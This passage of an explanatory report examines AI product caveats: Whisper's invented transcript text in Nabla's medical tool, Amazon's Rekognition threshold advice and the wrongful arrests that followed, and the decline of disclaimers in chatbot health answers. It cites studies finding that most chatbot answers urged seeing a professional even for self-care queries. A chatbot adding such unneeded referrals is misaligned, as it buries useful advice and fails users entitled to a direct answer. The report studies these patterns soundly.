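The figures also describe Whisper as of spring 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips that December, only 12 still produced invented text, an improvement they attributed to an update in November. They found one new case in a random sample of 250 clips from the full set. Transcription services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced no invented text on the 187 clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, they had picked those clips because Whisper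 failed on them, so the test would have missed a rival service that produced invented text only on other clips.

### Nabla's tool and the deleted recordings

The tool that Burke and Schellmann found in hospitals came from Nabla, a company with offices in France and the US. It transcribes a consultation and turns the transcript into a draft note. Its customers included Children's Hospital Los Angeles, and Nabla estimated that the tool had been used in 7 million visits.

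Burke and Schellmann also interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers who had come across invented text in Whisper's transcripts. One, who was studying public meetings, found it in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. A developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These rates are far higher than 1.4%, partly because a whole transcript has many more chances for error than a short clip. They are also informal counts from people with different recordings and settings. The investigation isn't entirely independent of the academic study, since Schellmann worked on both. Burke and Schellmann didn't identify any patient harmed by an invented sentence, and noted that the confidentiality of medical visits makes such harm hard to detect.

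OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was working to reduce hallucinations. In a statement printed in Fox's Healthcare IT News article, *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, it also distinguished between two groups of users. The usage policy prohibits those who use Whisper through OpenAI's servers from using it in "certain high-stakes decision-making contexts", while the model card contains only recommendations for those who download the weights. Hint Health, which had added OpenAI's paid Whisper service to its app for doctors, was in the first group. Nabla had trained its own version, presumably from the open weights, so it could ignore the recommendations without breaking OpenAI's rules.

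Nabla engineers Raison and Humeau responded within days in *How Nabla uses Whisper*. They wrote that the company had spent three years and $5 million on its own model, trained on 7,000 hours of medical conversations, because of Whisper's "well-documented limitations". After transcription, they wrote, software splits the draft note into separate facts, and a language model searches the transcript and the patient's other information for proof of each one. The clinician then reviews the note, and Nabla monitors clinicians' edits and complaints to find errors. Nabla said the tool had processed 9 million visits by then and that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue.

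Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, told the Associated Press that the company's tool erases the original audio for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Raison and Humeau replied that storing the audio of every consultation by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians could store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed.

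Both sides have a point. A leaked recording of a medical visit could do serious harm, but deleting the audio weakens Nabla's other checks more than the company acknowledged. The language model compares the note with the transcript, so if Whisper has invented a drug in the transcript, the same drug in the note will pass the check. Without the audio, the note can be checked against what was said only from the clinician's memory. The clinician would usually have to decide whether to save a recording before knowing that the note contained an error. Keeping the audio for a few days, until the clinician had signed the note, would have met much of Saunders's objection with less risk to privacy than keeping it indefinitely.

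### Where the caveat stopped

OpenAI's caveat reached Nabla, which understood the limitation and spent money on reducing it. The first four of the five steps from a known failure to a changed action had therefore worked, as had part of the fifth. But Nabla did not follow the recommendation to stay out of high-risk domains, because it considered its own model different enough.

The specific warning seems to have gone no further. In its product, Nabla reminded clinicians to review and edit each note before exporting it. This is guidance for use, but busy doctors also need to know which errors to look for. A doctor who knows that the model can add a fluent sentence after a pause will read a note differently from one who expects misspelt drug names. Burke and Schellmann found that most developers expect misspellings from transcription tools, and clinicians probably do too.

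Patients were even less likely to have seen Whisper's published limitations. Burke and Schellmann report that a California legislator, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, refused to sign a form that would have let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with companies including Microsoft. She objected to for-profit companies having the conversation. Forms like this let patients decide about privacy, but patients who agree would also benefit from knowing that the software can invent things, because they were in the room and could check their own notes.

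Deployers can also miss OpenAI's recommendation against using Whisper in high-risk domains if they get the model from another source. Microsoft's catalogue entry for *openai-whisper-large*, last updated in April 2025, has a summary written by ChatGPT with the weaker advice that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains". NVIDIA describes its version as "ready for commercial use", adds a disclaimer that AI output may be inaccurate or offensive, and links to OpenAI's model card for the rest.

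Cloudflare's *whisper-large-v3-turbo*, a page for programmers who run the model on the company's servers, has more practical information. Its list of settings includes two protections, neither of which is used by default. One filters the audio with a separate speech detector before Whisper processes it. The other stops Whisper from taking its previous text into account, which Cloudflare notes may help prevent "hallucination loops", in which the model keeps repeating itself.

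### Can a deployer reasonably depart from the card?

Nabla argues that a caveat about Whisper doesn't apply to a model that Nabla has retrained and added checks to. OpenAI's model card partly supports this. It describes fine-tuning as a way to improve the model for particular tasks, and its advice to test before deployment would make little sense if nobody could rely on the test results.

Later research suggests that adaptation can make a large difference. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a method that reduced inventions on audio without speech by more than 80% while keeping the accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal signals as it ran, which cut the rate for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) takes the simpler approach of listing Whisper's most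 common inventions so that software can find and remove them. This would catch "Thank you for watching!" but is unlikely to catch an invented drug name that appears only once.

The general defence is sound, because the original caveat may no longer apply once a model has been modified. But the deployer has to supply evidence, since even after Aparin and colleagues' adjustments, the model produced text for more than a quarter of the recordings without speech.

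*Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine* (Nabla, 2024) presents weak evidence. The company ran its model on the 187 clips from Koenecke and colleagues' study, had different reviewers check the output three times, and found no hallucinations. It concluded that Whisper's weaknesses could not be used to assess the company's model. But OpenAI's updated Whisper had transcribed 175 of those clips without hallucinating ten months earlier, and all five rival services had hallucinated on none of them. The test shows that Nabla's model doesn't share some failures of an old version of Whisper, but it doesn't measure how often the model invents text in a consulting room, where people interrupt each other, equipment beeps and the doctor falls silent to type.

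Nabla's other evidence depends on clinicians noticing mistakes. Nabla's *Raising the bar for AI powered clinical documentation* calls the number of edits "an excellent passive indicator of quality". The company introduces each major update to some users first and watches the effect. Edits are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but a doctor may leave a note unedited because it is accurate or because they signed it without reading it properly. Nabla most needs to know about plausible errors, which clinicians are least likely to correct.

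A better test would use recordings of real consultations, made with consent, including some with long pauses and some with patients who have speech difficulties. Reviewers who had not already seen the note would compare it with the audio. Nabla would then publish the rate of invented facts, ideally alongside the rate of errors in notes that doctors write themselves. If the tool did better than the doctors, it would be easy to justify ignoring OpenAI's recommendation. Hospitals and patients could not tell from what Nabla published in 2024 whether the tool did better.

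Nabla also told the Associated Press that its requirement for clinicians to approve notes "could change". Without that step, no one would check the notes against what the patient and doctor remember saying, and the case for departing from the card would be much weaker.

### Newer models and newer guidance

Transcription models have improved since then. They are usually measured by word error rate, which Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* defines as the number of wrong, added and missing words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. On Artificial Analysis' test, Whisper large-v3 has an error rate of 4.2% and the best model, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, has one of 2.3%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports that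 OpenAI's newest model for recorded audio, GPT-Transcribe, came out in 2026 and has an error rate of 3.31%.

These figures are a poor measure of invented text. In a consultation of 2,000 words, an invented ten-word sentence adds only half a percentage point to the error rate, the same as ten harmless one-word errors. The rate can't be calculated for a recording with no speech, because the correct transcript has no words.

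Direct measurements show that inventing text is no longer a problem specific to OpenAI, whatever was true in early 2024. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's model, tested several newer systems on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and another system did so for 29.3%. The study's own model, which learns to recognise when a signal is too uncertain to transcribe, wrote text for 4.5%.

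*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained other models, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, which could have passed on its defects. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

OpenAI claims that a small transcription model from December 2025 hallucinates 89% less than whisper-1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*. Like Anthropic's summary of hallucination in Sonnet 5, this claim doesn't include an absolute rate.

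OpenAI's guidance has changed more than its models' error rates. *Transcription*, its guide for developers in October 2026, advises them to test with realistic audio and track the errors that matter for their purpose. Its example is to "test medication names in a healthcare workflow". The guide treats healthcare as an ordinary use and does not repeat the 2022 model card's recommendation against use in high-risk domains.

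OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) gives more detail. Developers can now give the model a list of words to expect, such as drug names, and OpenAI tells them to check for "keyword hallucination", in which the model inserts a listed word that nobody said. This guidance is excellent because it names the failure, the condition that may cause it and the test to run. A clinic that supplied a long list of drugs would have good reason to run that test. The guide also recommends testing empty audio, but it treats this as a check of software behavior, alongside lost connections, and doesn't mention that a model may produce text from silence. OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe*, the page where a developer would look up the model, covers price and features but has no section on limitations.

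The binding rules have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including medicine, "without human review". A tool that drafts notes for a doctor to approve appears to comply. This rule is more realistic than asking hospitals not to use the model, but it relies almost entirely on the review, and doctors can review the notes well only if they have some idea of how the model fails.

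None of this guidance covers Whisper's open weights. OpenAI will shut down whisper-1, the version on its own servers, on 26 February 2027, but it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Hugging Face counted 7.8 million downloads of one version in one month of 2026. People who download it still get the old model card, which recommends against high-risk uses but doesn't mention silence.

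## Amazon's advice to police on face matching

OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" but left its customers to work out which domains those were. In July 2018, Amazon gave police much more exact advice about its face-matching service, Rekognition, telling them to disregard any match that scored below 99%. Six months later, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the only police client Amazon had publicly acknowledged, told a reporter that it set no minimum score.

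### What a confidence threshold does

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells Rekognition to programmers, who supply their own collections of photos to search. The software finds the face in a new picture, turns it into a list of numbers and compares that list with those of the faces in the collection. Each comparison produces a similarity score from 0 to 100. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* defines the threshold as the lowest score a customer will accept as a possible match. Amazon has called this setting both a similarity threshold and a confidence threshold.

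Raising the threshold removes false matches, in which the two photos show different people, but it also hides some true ones. Gizmodo found a slide from the sheriff's office in which a correct identification had scored 96.03%. A threshold of 99% would have hidden that match from the officers. Someone searching for a missing child may be willing to look through a few wrong faces to avoid overlooking the right one, but a false match does far more harm if officers are likely to arrest whoever comes up.

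The score is not the probability that a match is correct. When the person in the picture isn't in the collection, every match is wrong, however high its score. Route Fifty (2017), a news site for local government, confused the two when it reported that the county's system identified alleged criminals "with no less than 80 percent accuracy". Amazon's own explanation makes the mistake easy to make, because AWS says the score measures how likely two faces are to belong to the same person, although it adds that even 99% doesn't guarantee a match.

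### From 80% to 99%

Rekognition's default threshold for face searches is 80%, and a programmer who leaves the setting out gets the default.

*Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement* (Adzima, 2017), a guest post on Amazon's blog, described how the Washington County sheriff's office had built its system. Adzima, an analyst there, had loaded 300,000 booking photos into Rekognition and written a web page and a phone app that returned up to five faces per search. The post included the code for both, which set no threshold for the web page and a threshold of 0.85 for the phone app.

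The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* gives this figure as 85%, which is probably what Adzima meant. But Amazon's scale runs from 0 to 100, so the code as written would have accepted any face that scored above 0.85%, which is almost no threshold. Either way, Amazon had published sample code for police with a threshold far below 99%.

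In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, tested Amazon's Rekognition software with its default settings. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the test, which cost $12.33. The ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition and searched them for each of the 535 members of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. The software therefore mismatched roughly 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the others, although the numbers are small.

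Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. In a statement that Gizmodo quoted, the company said a threshold of 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that it guided police to use at least 95%. By the next day the figure had risen to 99%. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, wrote for Amazon that "we continue to recommend" at least that threshold for police, and that they should treat a match as only one input among others.

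Amazon had a point, because the ACLU tested only the default setting, and its result is a poor guide to how Rekognition performs at 99%. But a busy sheriff's office is most likely to use the default, which Wood conceded was "not the right setting" for public safety.

### How false matches grow with the database

The ACLU would have got more false matches with a larger collection of photos. Its 535 searches involved about 13.4 million comparisons between a politician and an arrest photo, so the 28 false matches amount to about 2.1 per million comparisons. That rate is low, but each search of Washington County's collection involved 300,000 comparisons.

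A search of the county's collection is equivalent to twelve searches of the ACLU's. In the ACLU's test, 507 of the 535 searches, or 94.8%, gave no false match. The chance that a search of the county's collection gives no false match is therefore 0.948 to the twelfth power, or about 52%. About 48% of searches of the county's collection would give at least one false match.

This estimate assumes independent comparisons, the same threshold and similar photos, and none of these assumptions is quite true. The county's collection went back to 2001 and must have included many people several times. A person who resembles someone with six booking photos may match all six, which would concentrate the false matches in fewer searches and make 48% too high. Police also search with stills from security cameras, while the ACLU used public photos of politicians. Poor images make true matches harder to find,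 but their effect on the number of false matches is less clear.

A more recent test shows the same effect at a higher threshold. In its service card for Rekognition, a document much like a model card, AWS reports that an outside laboratory tested the software at a threshold of 95 with clear, well-lit photos. In the worst-scoring of six demographic groups, Rekognition correctly rejected 99.99988% of pairs showing different people, which means 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. On the same assumptions as before, about 30% of searches against 300,000 photos would still return at least one false match.

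AWS tells customers in the card that larger collections are more likely to contain people who look alike. AWS doesn't work out what this means for a collection of a given size, and few police officers who read "99.99988%" would guess that almost a third of searches could return an innocent person. Amazon's advice to use a 99% threshold also doesn't account for collection size. A threshold that produces very few false matches in a small county's database could produce many in a national one.

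### The sheriff's answer and Amazon's

In January 2019, Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office whether it followed Amazon's advice. "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold," a spokesperson replied. *About-Face*, an analysis by the US watchdog group POGO, reports that the system showed the five closest faces however low they scored, which suggests that the county had not simply left the default threshold of 80% in place.

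The sheriff's office argued that the threshold didn't matter because it had always treated the results as leads rather than matches. It said investigators made the identification, and office policy barred them from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. A deputy had already told Police Magazine that the office confirmed each match by another method (*ACLU Demands Amazon Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tool to Law Enforcement*, 2018).

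This is a reasonable way to use the software. If the five faces on a list belong to five different people, at least four of them are wrong, and an officer who understands this has good reason to keep looking for evidence. The officer might be more tempted to accept a single face with a score of 99% without further checks. Adzima gives an example of the approach working well. After a theft from a hardware store, Rekognition returned four faces with scores above 80%, and one looked familiar. A detective then found a picture of that man on Facebook wearing the same hoodie as the thief, which was useful evidence because the software had not chosen him for his clothes.

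But Adzima's post also gives a reason to doubt human review. Before introducing the system, the office tested it on 20 pictures of people whose identities only a detective knew. Staff picked the face from the results that they thought matched best, and 75% of their choices were correct, so they got about five of the 20 wrong. Some of the 20 people may not have been in the collection, in which case the right answer was to pick nobody.

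Amazon's position was harder to follow. It had faulted the ACLU for using too low a threshold, but a spokesperson told Gizmodo that a police client was not irresponsible for not using a 99% threshold. Amazon wouldn't say whether it tracked the thresholds its clients used. According to POGO, an AWS general manager defended the county by saying that people reviewed every lead, and another AWS representative said its police were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Amazon then published new guidelines, which again called for 99% whenever police used the software for identification or in ways that could threaten civil liberties.

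Wood had asked police for both a 99% threshold and other evidence. Amazon's advice therefore doesn't support reconciling the statements above by arguing that 99% is necessary when officers rely on the software's answer and a lower threshold is fine when a person checks it. Amazon's documentation allowed lower thresholds where a larger set of possible matches was useful, such as in finding missing persons. An anonymous source told Gizmodo that the county used Rekognition in cases ranging from theft to homicide.

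### Why precise advice had so little effect

Unlike the Whisper card, Amazon's advice named the user, the setting and the value, so a programmer could have followed it by adding one line of code. But a programmer who added nothing got the default of 80%, and one who copied Amazon's published example for police got 80% or lower. The sheriff's office had also built its system a year before Wood's post. Amazon gave the office documentation and technical support but, according to the office, no direct training for investigators.

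The product didn't enforce the advice either. Amazon could have built in a minimum, as it has for face searches in streaming video, where the service raises any threshold below 80 to 80, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*. Advice about a setting is much more likely to work when the product already applies it, so Amazon could have set a default of 99% for accounts it knew belonged to police, and let them lower it deliberately when looking for a missing person. It could also have refused to run any search until the customer chose a threshold, though this would have been somewhat inconvenient for people sorting holiday photos.

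In *SearchFacesByImage*, AWS's reference page for programmers, the threshold is still optional and still defaults to 80%. The page doesn't mention 99%. Programmers have to find that figure in Amazon's general explanation of facial recognition, where AWS recommends it "for use cases where highly accurate face similarity matches are important" and gives public safety as an example.

The service card has more useful guidance for most customers. AWS advises them to collect representative pairs of photos, label each pair as the same person or different people, and try different thresholds until the error rates are acceptable. Unlike a fixed threshold, this method accounts for the customer's own cameras and population. It also requires far more work, and a sheriff's office that pays a few dollars a month for the service may not do it.

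### The moratorium

Amazon eventually replaced its advice to police with a ban. In June 2020, amid protests over police violence, it announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face comparison. The moratorium is still in the service terms that AWS (2026) updated in May. It bars police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, but not in searches for missing persons.

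Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that the FBI has confirmed using Rekognition. Amazon says its moratorium only ever applied to police forces conducting criminal investigations, so the FBI's use does not violate it. Amazon's compliance is also disputed. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition, docs differ*, a former employee alleged in a UK lawsuit that the company had sold the service to British police, which Amazon denies.

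AWS's terms set conditions for law enforcement agencies that are still allowed to use face comparison in criminal investigations. If an identification could affect someone's civil liberties, an "appropriately trained person" must examine the evidence independently and decide whether to act. Agencies must also train their staff and tell the public how they use the technology. These sections of the terms don't set a threshold. Amazon requires human review but only recommends the 99% threshold, which is close to the position the sheriff's office took in 2019.

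### Whether police treat matches as leads

The moratorium did not cover other companies' software. One of them, Clearview AI, has told potential investors that 3,100 US police departments use its tools. The main protection for people whose photos come up in these searches is usually a caveat, in a department's policy or on the results, that a match is only a lead.

Many police departments have ignored this advice. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 departments with detailed enough records of their face matching. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people whom the software had identified, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

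The figure is the share of departments that made at least one arrest without corroboration, so it doesn't show how often officers ignore the caveat. The 23 departments may also be unrepresentative, since the newspaper identified 75 that use the technology and most either didn't share suitable records or hadn't kept enough detail. Arrests without corroboration also aren't always wrongful. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four, and one of the people arrested pleaded guilty. Still, the results show that a written rule often fails to prevent the arrests it forbids.

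The case of Christopher Gatlin shows how officers can follow the wording of a caveat and still defeat its purpose. A detective investigating an assault near St. Louis used a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask to search a database of arrest photos, although the software's user manual called for a high-quality image. Under city policy, search results were "nonscientific" and officers could not use them as the "sole basis for any decision". The detectives therefore showed Gatlin's photo, among others, to the victim, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. The victim first discarded Gatlin's photo, and chose it only after a detective steered him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

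The detectives based Gatlin's arrest on a witness as well as the match, but the witness added little independent evidence. Face-matching software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who sees one of them beside less similar faces is likely to pick that person, guilty or not. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups. When the software is wrong, a higher threshold might make a mistaken identification more likely, since the innocent people who remain would be the closest lookalikes.

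Trained reviewers can still choose the wrong person. In Michigan, a trained examiner looked through hundreds of candidates from the state's software and chose Robert Williams, partly for the shape of his lips and the pattern of his facial hair. Detroit police arrested him for a theft he did not commit. Amazon's requirement that a trained person examine the evidence might not have protected him.

In other cases, the caveat never reached the officers who needed it. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator in Maryland gave police in one county the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, and told them it had come from facial recognition software. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. They had no reason to apply a rule about facial recognition, and Williams spent six months in jail.

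In January 2025 the Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests, and in 2026 Yu and Wessler listed 14. Some of the newly reported arrests, including that of Kimberlee Williams, are several years old, so the higher count doesn't mean that police have become more careless. Both counts are probably too low, and nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful arrests per search, because most departments don't have to disclose when they use the software.

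Two Florida police forces have recently faced such complaints. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) criticises Jacksonville officers for treating possible matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. In nearby Jacksonville Beach, police arrested a man who told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time of the crime. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that a facial recognition match was their key evidence against his alibi. He was later cleared and is now suing.

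ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a lawsuit against a Florence police detective. Florence police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, department policy treated face matches only as leads. In November 2026, a federal judge let the lawsuit go ahead, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

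A few places have replaced the general caveat with a more specific rule. Under its settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit no longer lets officers request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. These rules exclude the weak corroboration that detectives relied on in Gatlin's case, and a supervisor or judge can check whether officers followed them before anyone goes to jail.

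## Health answers from chatbots and search summaries

Some police officers acted on face matches without seeing the caveat that came with them. A chatbot can avoid this problem by putting the caveat in its answer. Some chatbots used to say they were not doctors when they answered medical questions. Many of the leading models now rarely do this, although they still tell most people who ask about a health problem to see a professional.

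*Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?* (Weinstock, 2026) cites a January 2026 OpenAI report that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, and that more than 5% of all prompts are about health. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, reach over 2 billion people a month, according to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

### The fall in disclaimers

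*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models added a disclaimer to medical answers. It tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions and 1,500 images. The questions came from common internet searches, with 100 on each of five topics: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. The images were 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, each with a question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Every model received each question or image three times.

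A statement counted as a disclaimer only if it described the model as not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a doctor did not count, because it doesn't mention the model's limits.

By this measure, the share of text answers with disclaimers fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025.

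The text figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changed from year to year. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added disclaimers to 57.2% of its text answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%, so the average depends heavily on which models are in it. But the rate also fell across OpenAI's own models, from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4 and zero with GPT-4.5. Across versions of GPT-4o, the rate on mammograms fell even faster, from 11.7% for the May 2024 version to 1.7% for August's and zero for November's. Sharma and colleagues could not tell what OpenAI had changed, because the company doesn't publish how these safety features work.

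The 1.05% for images is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for each model. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added them only to 3.1% of skin images. But Gemini 2.0 Flash added them to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average of the four models is about 10%, which would mean that disclaimers on images fell by roughly half. The same method gives almost exactly the published figures for images in 2023 and text in 2025.

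The disclaimers in text answers had never been well targeted. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but to only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be very dangerous. The disappearance of disclaimers therefore changed little for users with questions about drugs. Disclaimers in answers about medical images were better targeted. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, included one in its answers for 34% of all mammograms but for 52% of those most suggestive of cancer.

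Sharma and colleagues tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so their counts leave out any notice that an app displays next to the answer.

### Advice to see a professional

A model that never mentions its own limits may still send people to a doctor. Grok 3 added no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. They found that 89% of Grok 3's answers told the user to see a medical professional, in some cases urgently. Across all four models, 97% of the 908 answers recommended a professional in some form, if only in case the symptoms got worse.

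Unlike a fixed disclaimer, the advice became more urgent when the case was more serious. But it was often unnecessary. For the 77 queries that the researchers had judged suitable for self-care or a later appointment, most answers from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 still included advice to see a professional. Advice that appears in almost every answer may get no more attention than a disclaimer.

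Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, came closest to repeating the disclaimer count with newer models, though only for mental health. They described 19 cases from the viewpoints of a clinician, a relative and the person affected, then asked 41 models for recommendations and collected 35,055 answers. About 11% contained a disclaimer and 85% advised seeing a professional. They used a language model to count these, and the 85% figure is probably too high, since human checkers found such advice in only 74% of a sample where the language model found it in 85%.

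The table gives the results for some of these models when the prompt came from the person affected.

| Model | Advised seeing a professional | Included a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |

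Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by company or model generation. Some product lines, such as Google's Flash models, continued to drop disclaimers, but Grok 4.6 included them far more often than Grok 3 had in the earlier test.

That comparison needs caution, because the two studies' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ greatly. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental health answers, while Flathers and colleagues found them in 12% of its answers to people describing themselves. The two teams may have tested different versions of the model, and they certainly used different questions and ways of counting, which can evidently affect the results as much as several generations of models.

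All 41 models advised seeing a professional less often when the prompt read like a clinician's notes (66% of the time) than when it read like a message from a patient or relative (95%). This is sensible if the user is a clinician. But patients often have documents that clinicians wrote, and a model might respond to someone who pastes in a hospital letter as if they were a doctor.

### Google's warning under AI Overviews

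People who open ChatGPT know they are consulting an AI, but most people who use Google for health information never chose to consult one, as an article on a BMJ blog points out. They also can't switch AI Overviews off permanently. Google users therefore have more to learn from a warning.

In February 2026 the Guardian reported on where Google puts the disclaimer for its AI health summaries, in a story the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Health summaries first appear without a disclaimer. Users have to click "Show more" and read to the end of the longer version to find a note, in smaller, lighter type, that advises them to consult a professional and says "AI responses may include mistakes".

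Google did not deny this. A spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek medical advice, because the summaries often mention it in their main text "when appropriate", besides the disclaimer. This is a reasonable defence of the summaries that do mention it, and such advice could be more useful than the disclaimer. But it doesn't explain why the disclaimer comes last. Someone who stops after two sentences will never see it, and those who read far enough to see it are probably already the most careful readers.

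Tom Bishop, head of patient information at the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan, wanted the disclaimer at the very top, in type the same size as the rest of the text. This change would be easy to make. Google has also removed AI Overviews from some medical searches, which protects people whether or not they read warnings.

Even the label that identifies a summary as AI-written may not always appear. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, reported in October that some summaries on desktop computers had lost the "AI Overview" label, although the mobile version still had it. This could have been a test or a fault. Without the label, some users would have had no obvious sign that an AI had written the summary, and a disclaimer hidden behind a click would not have helped much.

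### A notice on every answer?

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, with wording that depends on how serious the case is. They argue that fluent, authoritative text leads people to mistake a model's answer for advice a clinician has approved, and that even a very accurate model is no substitute for a professional. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told the Guardian that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust". Pataranutaporn added that users may leave out important facts or misjudge their own symptoms, so even a model with good medical knowledge can give bad advice.

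*Large language models in nephrology*, a 2025 review of AI in kidney care, reports a more limited version of this view, in which some experts want a disclaimer on all advice to patients "at least in this early phase". On that view, developers could drop the disclaimer once the models were good enough.

One objection is that people soon stop noticing a message they see every time, an effect researchers have tested in controlled experiments on warnings. Too many disclaimers can also bury the answer. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark for medical answers in two languages, rates answers on a scale from no disclaimers to "disclaimer-saturated", where disclaimers dominate the response. Its example of light hedging is one brief disclaimer at the end.

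Another objection is that models have improved. Sharma and colleagues' results give this some support, because the models that interpreted images more accurately, and so had less need of disclaimers, also tended to add fewer of them (a correlation of −0.64). This doesn't show that developers removed disclaimers because the models had become more accurate, since newer models may simply have been both more accurate and less cautious.

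The strongest objection is that a sentence about when to seek care is more useful than one about the model. A user who is advised to go to hospital if a headache comes with a stiff neck and fever knows what to look for and what to do. Such advice is closer to use guidance than to a disclaimer.

Flathers and colleagues found that when they asked models about a particular kind of treatment, the models often named options that they themselves rated as poor first choices when given a full list. This was true of 50 of the 74 medical procedures that the models commonly recommended. The models usually attached conditions to these options. For a drastic procedure such as deep brain stimulation, the condition might be that other treatments had failed. A patient who missed the condition would get a seriously wrong impression, and a general disclaimer at the end would not correct it.

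This objection holds only if models give the right specific advice and are accurate enough that users don't need a general warning for everything else.

### How accurate the answers are

In a study by Tiller and colleagues, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, two experts judged 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). The researchers ran the tests in February 2025, 14 months before publication, and wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation on topics such as vaccines, stem cells and nutrition.

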